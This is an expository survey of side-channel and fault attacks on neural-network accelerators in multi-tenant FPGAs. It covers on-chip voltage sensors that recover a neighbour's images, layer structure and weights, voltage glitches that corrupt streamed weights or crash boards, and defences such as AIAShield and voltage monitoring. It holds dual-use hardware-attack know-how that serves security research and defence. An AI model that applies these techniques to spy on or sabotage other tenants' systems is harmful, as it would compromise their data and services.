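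The lack of real customers may partly be a result of this research. Ahmed and colleagues say that cloud providers avoid sharing chips because of security and privacy concerns. If so, the lack of a commercial service is not a fair reason to dismiss the attacks. But providers may also avoid sharing because chips are awkward to divide, and because a customer with a small job can rent a whole FPGA for an hour instead of part of one for a day.

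The experiments are therefore much more useful for planning a shared chip than for estimating the risk to a current F2 customer. They show that a shared power supply carries information between circuits that have no other connection, which a designer needs to know whatever the exact success rate.

Current FPGA users still face a related risk, because a chip with a single customer can contain circuits from several companies. AWS let F1 customers include blocks from outside suppliers in their designs, and makers of edge products can also buy parts of an FPGA design. A malicious block would share a power supply with the customer's neural network and could contain a hidden sensor to monitor that supply. The block's supplier would need a way to get the measurements out, perhaps through the block's normal output, but would not have to rent space on the chip or go near the device.

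## Observing a neighbour through the shared supply of an FPGA

A tenant on a shared FPGA can use the chip's own logic to build a rough voltage sensor, replacing the oscilloscope they cannot connect to its power pins. With such sensors, researchers have recovered a neighbouring network's inputs, most of its structure and a few of its weights. The researchers controlled both tenants in these experiments because shared FPGAs are not yet available to rent.

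### Turning voltage into a number

The usual sensor is a time-to-digital converter. On each clock tick, it sends a signal down a chain of identical, fast logic elements, and on the next tick it records how many the signal has passed. Logic slows when the supply voltage drops, so the count is lower.

Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, used a chain of 256 elements. A signal crosses each element in roughly 5 to 25 picoseconds, depending on the chip. The attacker sets an adjustable delay ahead of the chain so that the signal normally stops about halfway along, where the count can rise or fall (Meyers, 2026, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*).

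Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, that each element takes 20 picoseconds, and that the signal normally reaches element 128. A voltage drop that makes all the logic 0.2% slower puts the signal behind by

10 ns × 0.002 = 20 ps

This is the delay of one element, so the count falls to 127. If delay is inversely proportional to voltage, a drop of 2 millivolts on a 1-volt supply is enough to cause this. Averaging many readings can reveal smaller drops. A lag of 5 picoseconds is only a quarter of an element's delay, but with some random noise it lowers the count in about a quarter of the readings.

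Some attackers use a ring oscillator, a type of combinational loop that AWS's checks reject. It needs a longer measurement than a time-to-digital converter, which contains no such loop. Newer sensors measure delays in the chip's ordinary wiring, which Meyers says makes them harder to detect on a shared chip.

### From one pixel to one reading

A pixel value with more 1 bits makes the victim's multiplier switch more and draw more current. This lowers the shared voltage, which in turn lowers the neighbour's count. Moini and colleagues measured the voltage drop directly on a laboratory board without the usual smoothing capacitors. Bright pixels usually lowered the voltage by more than 2 millivolts, and the largest drops were about 6 millivolts. The drops would be smaller on an ordinary board.

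Similar shades can differ greatly in Hamming weight, the number of ones in their binary values. For example, 127 has a weight of 7 and 128 has a weight of 1. To turn Hamming weights into a picture, Etim and colleagues multiply them by 31, which stretches the range from 0–8 to 0–248. The two greys become 217 and 31, nearly white and nearly black. Pure black stays at 0 and pure white becomes 248, so a black-and-white drawing looks almost the same, while a smooth grey sky may break up into light and dark patches.

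Different values can also have the same Hamming weight. For example, 70 of the 256 possible pixel values contain exactly four ones. If all values are equally common, a perfect reading of the Hamming weight gives only about 2.5 of a pixel's 8 bits of information.

### Handwritten digits

Moini and colleagues chose a victim with inputs that are easy to tell apart: handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, with bright strokes on a background of exactly 0. The network was binarised (its weights were all +1 or −1), so its first layer only added and subtracted pixel values. The attacker did not need to know the weights, but the victim had to process the same image thousands of times, as a system watching an unchanging scene might, and the attacker had to record while the first filter passed over the image.

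The researchers averaged the readings for each pixel, filtered out slow drifts, picked a threshold to separate strokes from background, and then smoothed the picture. At best, its correlation coefficient with the original was 0.79 on a local board and 0.72 on a rented Amazon F1 chip.

The attack used 3,000 runs on the local board and 6,000 on Amazon's, although a digit was recognisable after about 200 local runs. Moving the sensor away from the victim lowered the correlation to 0.66 on the local board and 0.55 on Amazon's, where the move put the two circuits on separate pieces of silicon in one package.

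The black background made the images considerably easier to recover. When the researchers raised its value from 0 to 1, an invisible change, the correlation on the local board fell from 0.82 to 0.62. With pictures of clothes, they recovered outlines but not textures. The repeated images did not have to match exactly. Random errors in the lowest bit of some pixels, like those from a camera, lowered the correlation only from 0.83 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

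The 2020 paper lists victim clocks of 50 to 120 MHz, although Etim and colleagues describe the work as slowing the victim to between 1 and 5 MHz. The fastest clocks in the paper are within the normal range for cloud accelerators, so an attacker can recover at least simple, repeated images at realistic speeds.

### Layers, circuit settings and weights

Recovering a network's structure is easier in one respect, because the attacker does not have to tell individual numbers apart. Different types of layer do different amounts of work, and the chip draws less power between layers, while it waits for the next layer's settings and weights. In *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues first profiled networks whose structure they knew. Their attack then identified over 90% of the layers and layer settings in each of three test networks,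 including 94.5% for VGG16, an image-recognition network.

The attacker in this experiment saw neither inputs nor outputs. The attack can identify only the layer types and settings covered in profiling, and it cannot identify connections that skip layers. It also used ring oscillators, so a provider that runs the same checks as AWS would block this version.

To go further, an attacker usually needs to know how the circuit does the arithmetic. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) used a time-to-digital converter to recover the number of parallel units and the numerical precision of accelerators built with FINN, an open-source tool that makes a custom circuit for each network. One trace gave the right settings over 95% of the time, and averaging four traces with different inputs gave them every time.

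The conditions were fairly noisy, with every stage of the accelerator busy and the chip's processor running Linux. But the attacker knew the network, the tool and the list of possible settings, and had a sensor synchronised with the accelerator. Meyers also recovered the degree of parallelism after profiling one board and attacking another of the same type. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the circuit when the victim uses a public tool with a limited choice of settings. A custom circuit would be much harder to identify, because the attacker would have no labelled traces to compare it with.

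In *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues targeted the weights of a binarised network with correlation power analysis, the guess-and-check method that also worked on the Jetson boards. They needed 25,000 traces from a time-to-digital converter, compared with 400 from an oscilloscope connected to the board. The attacker knew the inputs and the network's structure, and the sensor started at the same moment as the victim.

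They show results for three weights, each either +1 or −1, so there were only 2³ = 8 combinations to test. The signal from one arithmetic unit was too weak, so they put 256 copies of it on the chip, all doing the same calculation. They expect the attack to work with fewer copies but more traces. If a single copy gives a signal 256 times weaker and the noise stays the same, the attacker needs about 256² = 65,536 times as many traces, or 1.6 billion.

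A real accelerator also has many multipliers, but they usually work on different numbers, so their signals add up less neatly. Meyers considers weights much harder to extract than structure, especially from highly parallel accelerators, and this experiment offers little evidence to the contrary.

### Photographs from one filter

In October 2026, Etim and colleagues moved from small grey digits to colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from ImageNet, a database sorted into 1,000 categories. The victim was one filter from the first layer of VGG-19, a network similar to VGG16, without the other filters or layers. The filter takes a 3 × 3 patch of the image in red, green and blue, multiplies the values by 27 weights and adds up the products.

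This circuit ran at a reduced speed of 25 MHz, while the sensor took 50 million readings a second. Each recording held 2²⁰ readings (about a million) and lasted 21 milliseconds. This covered only half an image, so the victim had to process the same image again for the other half. The sensor took about 42 readings for each value the filter produced.

A full colour image needed six recordings, compared with thousands of runs for the digits. It took 33 minutes, nearly all of it spent copying data off the board. The researchers expect a faster connection to reduce this to less than a second.

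However, the researchers had strengthened the signal by increasing the victim's power consumption "based on the Hamming Weight of the pixel value". They argue that this only enlarges an existing leak, but it also strengthens the relationship that the attack relies on. In an unmodified accelerator, the weights and running totals also affect the switching, and the experiment does not show how clearly a neighbour could read the pixels under those conditions.

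### Recovered greys and invented colours

If an accelerator processes red, green and blue one after another, the attacker can record each colour separately. Faster designs usually process all three at once, so the attacker gets one combined signal and a greyscale picture. Etim and colleagues recoloured their greyscale pictures with a publicly available model, which guesses plausible colours from a picture's content.

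They scored the results on five photographs in two ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel errors:

PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(e)

Here e is the root-mean-square error as a fraction of the full brightness range. An error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.2 gives 14, so a higher decibel value means a smaller error. The other score, structural similarity, compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images.

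| Picture compared with the original photograph | PSNR (decibels) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shrunk to 222 × 222 pixels and enlarged again | 28.3 | 0.78 |
| Greyscale picture from the sensor | 14.3 | 0.42 |
| The same picture after recolouring | 14.2 | 0.42 |
| Picture from separate colour recordings | 14.8 | 0.43 |

The recolouring model made the pictures look more convincing but did not make them more accurate. On three of the five photographs, it lowered both scores. A red car might come out blue, and the attacker would have no way to tell. With separate recordings, the colours come from the victim's data, although the average scores were only slightly higher. The improvement was clearest on the three photographs with the most colour.

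The first row of the table shows how much detail is lost through the filter's output size alone. The recovered pictures are much less accurate than that limit allows, with a typical error of about a fifth of the brightness range. In tests with simple patterns, large black and white areas came out well, but fine checkerboards were distorted and smooth gradients turned into bands.

All these pictures also depend on the optimistic assumption that the signal measures brightness, so the researchers regard them as a best case.

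### Recognising the subject

In their other attack, Etim and colleagues used Hamming weights and tried only to identify the subject of the photograph. They converted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into Hamming-weight pictures and trained five types of neural network to classify them.

They first tested these classifiers on 50,000 other photographs, with Hamming weights calculated in software. The classifiers picked the right category out of 1,000 in 59% to 74% of cases, compared with 72% to 84% for the same types of network on normal photographs. Error-free Hamming weights therefore keep most of the information a classifier needs, even though they lose much of the information about each pixel.

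The results from real traces were much weaker. The researchers tried nine photographs, six with very high contrast and three with very low contrast. The most successful classifier recognised four of the nine, and the one that had scored 74% in software recognised two. No classifier recognised a low-contrast photograph. At least one classifier recognised each high-contrast photograph, but most of the answers were wrong, so an attacker would not know which one to believe.

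Nine images are too few to give a reliable success rate. The researchers also chose them from the extremes of contrast in ImageNet, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary photographs.

### Speed, noise and prior knowledge

At the 100 to 300 MHz of typical cloud accelerators, the same sensor would take 3 to 11 readings per output value instead of 42. Etim and colleagues point out that faster sensors exist and that an attacker could average several runs of the same image, but they did not test either approach or try any other clock speed.

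They also left out the noise that other tenants and the rest of the network would add. The effect of a complete first layer is hard to predict. Its other filters process the same pixels, which might strengthen the signal. Liu and colleagues similarly found that FINN circuit designs with more parallelism revealed more about the image. Deeper layers working on a different image at the same time would probably just add noise.

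The attacker must also find the right moment to record. Zhang and colleagues keep one sensor running to detect when a heavy computation begins, then switch on the others. This timing is accurate enough to tell layers apart, but matching readings to pixels requires much finer alignment. Etim and colleagues needed up to several minutes of processing per image to correct timing errors, even though they controlled the victim.

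Finally, they trained their classifiers on the same 1,000 categories that the victim's photographs came from. To spy on a hospital's scans, an attacker would need many similar, labelled scans.

### Replacing pixel values

Etim and colleagues tried to protect the victim by changing its images before the accelerator processed them. A fixed table replaces each pixel value with one that has a different Hamming weight, changing the pixel's brightness by at most 30, 60 or 90 levels.

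The defence looked promising in the first results. The researchers showed the six high-contrast photographs to each of seven trained classifiers, which included two versions each of two networks. The classifiers gave 16 correct answers out of 42 without the defence, and only 6 with a maximum change of 30 levels.

They then tested the defence in software on 50,000 photographs and let the attacker adapt. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works (Kerckhoffs's principle). The table is fixed, so an attacker who knows it can apply it to their own photographs and retrain on the results.

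| Network and maximum change | Victim's accuracy, before and after | Attacker's accuracy, before and after | Attacker's accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 30 levels | 72.4% → 28.5% | 63.6% → 60.6% | 57.4% |
| VGG-19, 90 levels | 72.4% → 2.4% | 63.6% → 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt, 30 levels | 84.1% → 73.2% | 74.2% → 72.2% | 73.4% |
| ConvNeXt, 90 levels | 84.1% → 49.8% | 74.2% → 66.6% | 71.5% |

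The defence harmed the victim far more than the attacker, even before the attacker retrained. At 90 levels, retraining helped every type of network, and one rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. In a few cases with smaller changes, retraining made the attacker slightly worse, probably because it was brief. A real attacker could keep the original classifier in those cases.

The defence failed partly because of how the researchers filled in the table. For each value i, they chose the replacement j with the largest

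|j − i| / |HW(j) − HW(i)|

This favours a big change in brightness, which causes errors in the victim's network, and a small change in Hamming weight, the only quantity the attacker sees. With a limit of 30 levels, the average pixel changed by 29 levels of brightness but only one level of Hamming weight.

The researchers suggest reversing the priority, for example by replacing 128 with 127. Under the same limit, this would change brightness by an average of 15.6 levels and Hamming weight by 3.5. They have not tested this version. It should harm the victim's accuracy less, but an attacker could retrain against any fixed table. They expect a secret pattern that changes with every image to hold up better.

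### AIAShield and calculated noise

Another way to protect the victim is to add noise to the power supply, but an attacker can average random noise away. An earlier system called an active fence draws extra current to even out the voltage. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) reports that the fence raised the number of traces needed to break the AES cipher by a factor of 167. It also doubled the circuit's area and increased power consumption by half.

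Their own defence, AIAShield, calculates noise that misleads the neural network an attacker uses to interpret the traces. It protects the structure of the victim's network rather than its inputs. The defender first trains a stand-in for the attacker's network, called f, on traces from a similar board. If T is a trace and M is the true structure, the defender looks for the noise Δt that makes the error as large as possible:

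maximise L(f(T + Δt), M)

Here L measures the difference between the structure that f predicts and the real one. While the victim's network runs, ring oscillators beside it produce this noise by drawing extra current at the calculated moments. In another version, the noise steers the attacker towards a structure that the defender chose because it performs badly.

Yan and colleagues tested the second version on an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design. They used randomly generated networks that classify small colour photographs with 60.3% accuracy on average. Networks built and trained from the structures the attacker recovered reached 42.9%, compared with 51.8% when the defence used random noise. On handwritten digits the defence made little difference. The stolen structures reached 93.8% and the originals 95.4%, because even a poor structure can learn such an easy task. The noise circuit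 adds about 10% to the accelerator's logic.

The attacker in these tests could use a different network from the defender's stand-in. When the attacker used one of four other designs, the stolen structures reached 45.1% to 49.9% on the colour photographs, so the noise still worked but lost much of its advantage over random noise. Yan and colleagues report no test in which the attacker retrained on traces recorded with the defence on.

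That test matters because AIAShield calculates one noise pattern for each protected network and uses it for every input, although Etim and colleagues describe the noise as dependent on the input and therefore harder for an adaptive attacker to learn. An attacker who knows the method could calculate similar patterns for many networks of their own, record the protected traces and train on them. These patterns would not match the defender's exactly, so the retraining might only partly succeed, but nobody has measured this.

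One advantage of a fixed pattern over random noise is that averaging cannot remove it. But on a service that bans ring oscillators, as AWS does, the provider would have to install AIAShield itself or exempt it from the ban.

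## Disturbing a neighbour through the shared supply of an FPGA

The power wiring that lets a tenant sense a neighbour's voltage also lets the tenant lower it. Around 2020, researchers began using this effect to make neural networks on shared FPGAs give wrong answers. Two of the experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, a few dozen well-chosen disturbances ruined the accuracy of several networks. In the other, a larger attacking circuit did not reduce a network's accuracy at its normal clock speed. As in the eavesdropping experiments, the researchers controlled both tenants.

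### How a voltage drop uses up the timing margin

As described earlier, the clock period t_clk must be at least as long as the total delay of the slowest path, here called t_path. A voltage drop lengthens that delay, but the clock keeps ticking at the same rate because its circuits usually have their own power rail. If delay is inversely proportional to voltage, a drop from V₀ to V changes the condition to

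t_clk ≥ t_path · V₀/V

Design software allows for some slowing of the circuit by setting a longer clock period than the circuit needs. Boutros and colleagues measured this margin on the Stratix 10, a large Intel FPGA. Intel's software recommended clock periods 5% to 21% longer than the slowest path needed, with an average of 13%.

In *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier (2021) measured how far an attacker could lower the voltage on the same model of board. When they switched on 30,000 ring oscillators at once, the 0.9-volt supply fell to 0.80 volts at the centre of the attacker's region and then settled at 0.863 volts.

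Together, the two sets of measurements show roughly which circuits would fail. At 540 MHz, the clock period is 1.85 nanoseconds, so any path that takes longer may produce a wrong value.

| Timing margin | Slowest path at 0.9 V | At 0.863 V (settled) | At 0.80 V (initial dip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.76 ns | 1.84 ns | **1.98 ns** |
| 13% | 1.64 ns | 1.71 ns | 1.84 ns |
| 21% | 1.53 ns | 1.60 ns | 1.72 ns |

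Only the circuit with the smallest margin fails, and only during the initial voltage dip. Attackers therefore switch their load on and off instead of leaving it on. The board's voltage regulator reacts too slowly to prevent the dip. Gerber (2025) found in *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* that the regulator on the AMD ZCU104 board switches about 800,000 times a second, so it can take over a microsecond to respond.

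The circuit with a 13% margin survives by only 0.01 nanoseconds, which is less than the uncertainty in the calculation. Each voltage reading covered 10 microseconds, so the true dip may have been deeper but shorter. But the dip was smaller farther from the attacker, where a neighbour's circuit would be. Boutros and colleagues used a new board, and they expect the margin to shrink as the transistors age.

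### Corrupting weights on their way into the chip

Many FPGA accelerators cannot hold a whole network in on-chip memory, so they fetch the weights from external memory as needed. The weights arrive in small packages, one per clock tick. *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020; presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021) attacks this transfer. If a voltage drop delays a package, the receiver may read it twice and miss the next one.

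Suppose four packages carry the weights 4, −6, 9 and 2, one each, and the network multiplies them by the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1 and adds the products. The sum should be 4 − 6 + 18 + 2 = 18. If the receiver reads −6 twice, −6 replaces the third weight, 9, and the sum becomes 4 − 6 − 12 + 2 = −12.

The researchers divided a ZCU104 between a victim and an attacker, whose power-wasting circuits took up 13.38% of the chip. The attacker used a time-to-digital converter to detect when the victim was loading weights, because the voltage is steadier then. Each disturbance lasted only 50 nanoseconds, and none crashed the board.

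In a separate reliability test, a ring-oscillator circuit corrupted the intended package in 84.84% of attempts. A version that passes the usual check for combinational loops did so in 58.91%.

Most packages are not worth corrupting, so the attacker also needs a way to choose which ones to target. Rakin and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which starts with random packages, generates new candidates by combining the positions of earlier ones, and keeps those that cause the largest errors. After many steps, the attacker adds the best package to the list of targets and searches for the next.

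A white-box attacker can run this search on a software copy of the network. A black-box attacker has to disturb the real accelerator, send it test images and see how much its outputs change. This attacker needs to know when the weights are in transit, but does not need to know their values or the network's layers.

| Network | Attacker | Aim | Attacks needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | White-box | Misclassify everything | 1 | Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 0.2% |
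| ResNet-50 | White-box | Misclassify ostriches | 20 | Every ostrich misclassified, overall accuracy fell from 73.0% to 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Black-box | Misclassify ostriches | 26 | Every ostrich misclassified, overall accuracy fell from 73.0% to 47.0% |
| YOLOv2 | Black-box | Miss people in photographs | 20 | Average precision for people fell from 0.60 to 0.05 |

The white-box figures are the best of three runs, while the black-box figures are measurements from the FPGA. The paper's introduction gives 20 attacks for the black-box result on ResNet-50, but its table of measurements gives 26.

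The attacker chose which class the network would get wrong, but not which class it would output instead. The attack on the ostrich class also made the network much less accurate on other classes. A user would probably notice that a classifier had lost a third or more of its overall accuracy, so this attack is easier to notice than its single-class target suggests.

The black-box search also needs many queries. With the published settings, 26 rounds involve more than 10,000 trials. ResNet-50 took 0.59 seconds per image on this board, so the search would take at least 1.7 hours, even with one image per trial. A service could make the search much harder by limiting queries or monitoring its own accuracy for sudden changes.

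### An accelerator that kept its accuracy

Boutros and colleagues gave their attacker a much larger share of the chip. The attacking circuits used 33% to 37% of its general-purpose logic, and one version also used about 42% of its multipliers and 41% of its memory blocks. The circuits they used against the neural network wasted power without combinational loops, by keeping ordinary logic busy and repeatedly stopping and restarting its clock. Designers often stop the clocks of idle circuits to save power, so the researchers warn that an honest tenant could disturb a neighbour by accident.

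They first tried the attack on simple test circuits that detect late signals. It caused errors at clock speeds that Intel's software reported as safe, even when the attacker and the victim had separate regions. Separation did make the attack harder, since an attacker using ring oscillators had to switch on about 75% of them to cause such errors, compared with about 50% when the two designs were intermingled.

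The researchers then replaced the test circuits with an accelerator that ran MobileNet-V1 and held all its weights in on-chip memory. It classified the same 50,000 photographs with the attack off and with it on. At the rated speed of 540 MHz, accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

They also increased the clock speed to measure the accelerator's margin. Without the attack, it could run 27% to 31% faster than its rated speed before accuracy fell, and with the strongest attack it could still run 18% faster. The attack therefore seems to have slowed the accelerator's critical paths by about 8% to 11%. This is close to the 12.5% that a drop from 0.9 to 0.80 volts would cause in the simple model above, so the attack probably worked as intended but did not use up the margin.

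At much higher speeds, the accelerator's control logic failed, so it stopped before processing all the photographs. An attacker who exceeds such a design's margin may therefore stop the service rather than change its answers.

### Why the two results differ

| | Rakin and colleagues | Boutros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | AMD Zynq UltraScale+ | Intel Stratix 10 |
| Victim's clock | 150 to 300 MHz | 540 MHz |
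| Timing margin | Not reported | 27% to 31% before accuracy fell |
| Weights | Arrive from external memory | Stay on the chip |
| Where faults land | In chosen weight packages | Anywhere in the accelerator |
| Timing of the disturbance | Matched to the weight transfer | Periodic, regardless of the victim's work |
| Use of the victim's outputs | Guides the black-box search | None |
| Result | Severe errors after 1 to 175 attacks | No loss of accuracy at the rated clock |

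The strength of the attacking circuit does not explain the difference, because the larger circuit did less damage. A more robust network is not an obvious explanation either, because Boutros and colleagues used the predecessor of MobileNetV2, the most fragile network that Rakin and colleagues tested on ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect, since the predecessor has a different design and ran with 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers.

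The strongest evidence concerns the search. When Rakin and colleagues corrupted 100 random packages in VGG-11, accuracy fell only from 90.23% to 90.04%. When they corrupted 77 packages chosen by the search, it fell to 10.94%. A network can tolerate many random errors, so even if the undirected attack on the Stratix 10 had caused some, accuracy might not have changed.

Boutros and colleagues point out that the attack of Rakin and colleagues would not work on an accelerator that keeps all its weights on the chip, since there would be no weight transfer to disturb. Keeping only some of the weights there gives much less protection. When Rakin and colleagues stored the three most sensitive layers of a small network on the chip, the attack's search found targets in other layers, and the number of attacks needed rose only from 14 to 29.

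The importance of feedback is harder to judge because a white-box attacker can choose targets without seeing the victim's outputs, while a black-box attacker uses those outputs in place of knowing the weights. When the researchers sent the packages in a new random order each time, the black-box search became much less effective, and a network was still 53.3% accurate after 180 attacks. They note that such shuffling can use much more energy, up to nine times as much in one earlier design.

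The clock speeds in the table are a poor guide to the margins, because a slow clock can have a tight margin if the circuit has long paths. Rakin and colleagues do not report the margin of the memory connection they attacked, so it may have been the weakest part of their design. *GlitchSnipe* (Dana, Monfared and colleagues, 2026) found that even minor changes in a circuit's placement can make it much more or less susceptible to voltage faults.

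Gerber later tried a similar attack on another ZCU104. The victim was AMD's ready-made neural-network accelerator, running the object detector YOLOv3 and a handwritten-digit network. The attacker repeatedly switched a load on and off, but did not time it to the victim's work or search for sensitive weights. Whenever the board kept running, every output was bit-for-bit identical to the normal one.

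The accelerator and attacking circuit were both different, so this was not a strict replication. It does show that using a ZCU104 is not enough for the attack to succeed. It also suggests that the accelerator in Gerber's test had enough margin to avoid errors altogether, since even harmless errors would probably have changed a few bits of the output.

The two original results are therefore compatible. An attacker can do severe damage if the victim streams its weights through a connection with little timing margin and the attacker can find the weights that matter. A stronger but undirected disturbance may do nothing to an accelerator that has a wide timing margin and keeps its weights on the chip. The missing experiment would use the same attack on both kinds of accelerator on the same board.

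### Using a voltage sensor to time the faults

An attacker who cannot see the victim's outputs or pick out individual weights can still target a particular layer. Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) did this in *DeepStrike* on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board. The victim ran LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, with 96.17% accuracy.

The attacker first recorded how the voltage varied from layer to layer while the victim ran normally. A detector then identified the start of the first layer, and the attacker used the recorded pattern to decide how long to wait before disturbing a later layer. The attacker did not know the network's details in advance and had no access to its inputs or outputs.

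The second convolutional layer was the most sensitive. Disturbing it 4,500 times during a classification lowered accuracy by up to 14%. Disturbances at random moments did less damage, so timing them with the sensor helped. This loss is still small compared with the collapse that Rakin and colleagues caused with a few dozen attacks. Each disturbance in LeNet-5 affected a passing calculation that the attacker could not choose precisely, whereas a corrupted weight can affect many calculations in the same layer.

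Luo and colleagues also examined how the chip's multiplier blocks fail. Designers often run these blocks at twice the speed of the surrounding logic, which leaves less margin for delay. Some faults produced unpredictable numbers. In others, the block ran late, returning its previous result first and the correct one a clock cycle later. The researchers suggest that a long sum can absorb some of these late results, which may be why the fully connected layers were less affected.

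In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) made a network on an FPGA misclassify an input in a targeted way by disturbing its final step, which picks the class with the highest score, just once. They disturbed the clock, not a shared power supply. A neighbouring tenant would have to cause an equally precise fault through the supply, which is harder than lowering the accuracy of a whole layer.

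### Crashing the whole board

Denial of service requires much less precision. The attacker only has to draw enough current, abruptly enough, to make the board fail. They don't have to know what the victim is computing, find sensitive weights or see any outputs.

Boutros and colleagues crashed their Stratix 10 board whenever they switched on more than 87.5% of their ring oscillators, a load that occupied about 38% of the chip. They had to power-cycle the server before they could reload the FPGA. On the same model of board, Provelengios and colleagues lost contact with the FPGA using only 30,000 oscillators, or 1.6% of its lookup tables (the small memories that implement its logic). The reason for the difference is unclear, but it means that an operator cannot set a safe limit based only on how much of the chip a tenant uses.

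The attack does not depend on ring oscillators, which are easy to detect. Provelengios and colleagues also crashed the board with a circuit that resembles ordinary AES encryption. This circuit took up more of the chip than ring oscillators did, but a checker would have to analyse what its logic does to identify it as malicious.

In Gerber's experiment, repeatedly switching 12,000 power-wasting cells left the ZCU104 running normally, but switching 13,000 crashed it. The board usually ran for a few seconds before crashing, and the network's outputs were still correct during that time. An attacker on such a board could therefore find it easier to stop the neighbour's network than to change a single bit of its output.

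Gerber traced the crash to a power rail that had shut down. The regulator's protection against voltages that are too high or too low probably triggered the shutdown, although Gerber did not confirm this. On the ZCU104, the same rail also supplies the Arm processor beside the FPGA logic, because the board joins two supplies that the chip keeps separate internally. A tenant confined to the FPGA can therefore also stop software on the processor.

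A crash also stops the attacker's circuit, and the operator can restart the board and remove the suspected tenant. That may be enough in a data centre with spare machines, but it would be of little help to someone relying on an edge device to control a robot.

### Sending a circuit to the wrong region

An attacker can also cause faults while the operator is loading a tenant's circuit. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) describes an attack that corrupts a partial bitstream during loading. The errors become part of the circuit, so they remain after the attacker stops. However, the bitstream includes a checksum, a short value calculated from its data. When the checksum was on, it detected every corrupted bitstream, according to *FLARE*.

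*FLARE* avoids this check by targeting the part of the bitstream that specifies where the circuit should go. The data stay intact, so the checksum still matches, but the chip loads the circuit into the wrong region and overwrites part of another tenant's circuit. The tenant that requested the circuit doesn't get it either, so one attack can harm two tenants. The damage lasts until the operator reloads the chip.

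The attacker in this experiment already had a circuit on the chip and could read a status register showing when the loading system was busy. Bitstreams have a fixed structure, so the attacker could estimate when the address would arrive. The disturbance lasted 200 microseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for the earlier attack.

The researchers attacked each of two kinds of victim circuit 10,000 times on a PYNQ-Z1. In the first test, the victims were groups of simple adders, and the attack consistently caused errors in at least one group. In the second, the victims were two AES encryption circuits. One consistently produced wrong results after five attempts, while the other was never affected, which the researchers attribute to its position on the chip.

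*FLARE* does not test a neural network. Overwriting part of an accelerator would probably stop it or corrupt its outputs, but nothing in the experiment suggests that an attacker could choose a particular wrong answer. The attack also depends on a loading system that tenants can observe. Hiding the status register and including the address in the checksum would be natural fixes, but *FLARE* tests neither.

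### Voltage monitoring as a defence

An operator can use the same kinds of sensor as an attacker to watch for sudden voltage drops. The difficulty is reacting quickly enough.

Provelengios and colleagues spread 218 sensors across their Stratix 10, using less than 1% of its logic. The voltage is lowest near the centre of an attack, so the sensors can also show which region is responsible, and about 50 were enough to do this correctly. When the voltage in a region fell below a threshold, the system stopped that region's clock. This took up to 21 microseconds, fast enough to prevent the encryption-like circuit from crashing the board.

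Stopping the clock does not stop a circuit that oscillates by itself. *LoopBreaker* (Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues) therefore disconnects all the wiring in the attacker's region, using a command that AMD's UltraScale+ chips normally carry out when loading a new circuit. This takes about 1.5 microseconds, whereas replacing the attacker's circuit with an empty one takes 200 microseconds.

| Event | Duration |
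|---|---|
| One disturbance by Rakin and colleagues | 0.05 microseconds |
| Nassar and colleagues disconnect the attacker | 1.5 microseconds |
| A realistic attack crashes the board, according to Nassar and colleagues | At least 12 to 26 microseconds |
| Provelengios and colleagues stop the attacker's clock | Up to 21 microseconds |
| The disturbance in *FLARE* | 200 microseconds |

These times explain why monitoring works much better against crashes than against wrong answers. Nassar and colleagues tested an attacker who used 30% of the chip, had a circuit without an obvious combinational loop, and knew the most destructive way to switch it. This attacker crashed the undefended board in all 20 runs. The defence prevented every crash, but the attacker still caused timing faults in every run.

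The victim in these tests was deliberately given almost no timing margin to make it easy to disturb, so fault rates would be lower for many real designs. When the attacker did not know the best switching pattern, the defence also reduced the chance of a fault from 90% to 42.5%. It could not prevent crashes when ring oscillators occupied 30% or more of the chip.

*FLARE* argues that both defences would probably miss its short disturbance, because they rely on an attack continuing for some time. That is doubtful, since 200 microseconds is much longer than either defence takes to react. However, the second defence sends its command through the port that loads new circuits, and *FLARE* attacks while that port is busy, so the operator might have to interrupt the loading first. Testing the attack against either defence would settle the question.

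It is also hard to tell an attack from ordinary work. Nassar and colleagues had no false alarms when the neighbouring tenant compressed and decompressed images, but Rakin and colleagues found that YOLOv2 itself caused voltage swings at least as large as those from their attack. A voltage threshold low enough that a busy neural network doesn't trigger it might also miss the attack, while a more sensitive one might shut down honest tenants. For this reason, Rakin and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to detect their attack from voltage alone.

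The sensors also change over time. In *NonSense*, researchers aged an FPGA by running it hot and above its normal voltage for 535 hours. A ring oscillator slowed by 2.6%, which in the simple model above looks like a drop of about 26 millivolts on a 1-volt supply. A time-to-digital converter's reading fell by 44%. Most of the change happened in the first 100 hours, so an operator who calibrates the sensors only on a new chip could soon get false alarms. Temperature is harder to correct for, because warming the chip made some sensors faster and others slower.

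Gerber notes that AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ chips, including the one on the ZCU104, have a built-in monitor that can detect abnormal voltages and lock down the chip. An operator could tune this monitor to detect a hostile tenant, but the FPGAs in Amazon's F1 servers did not have one. Locking down the whole chip would also stop every other tenant.

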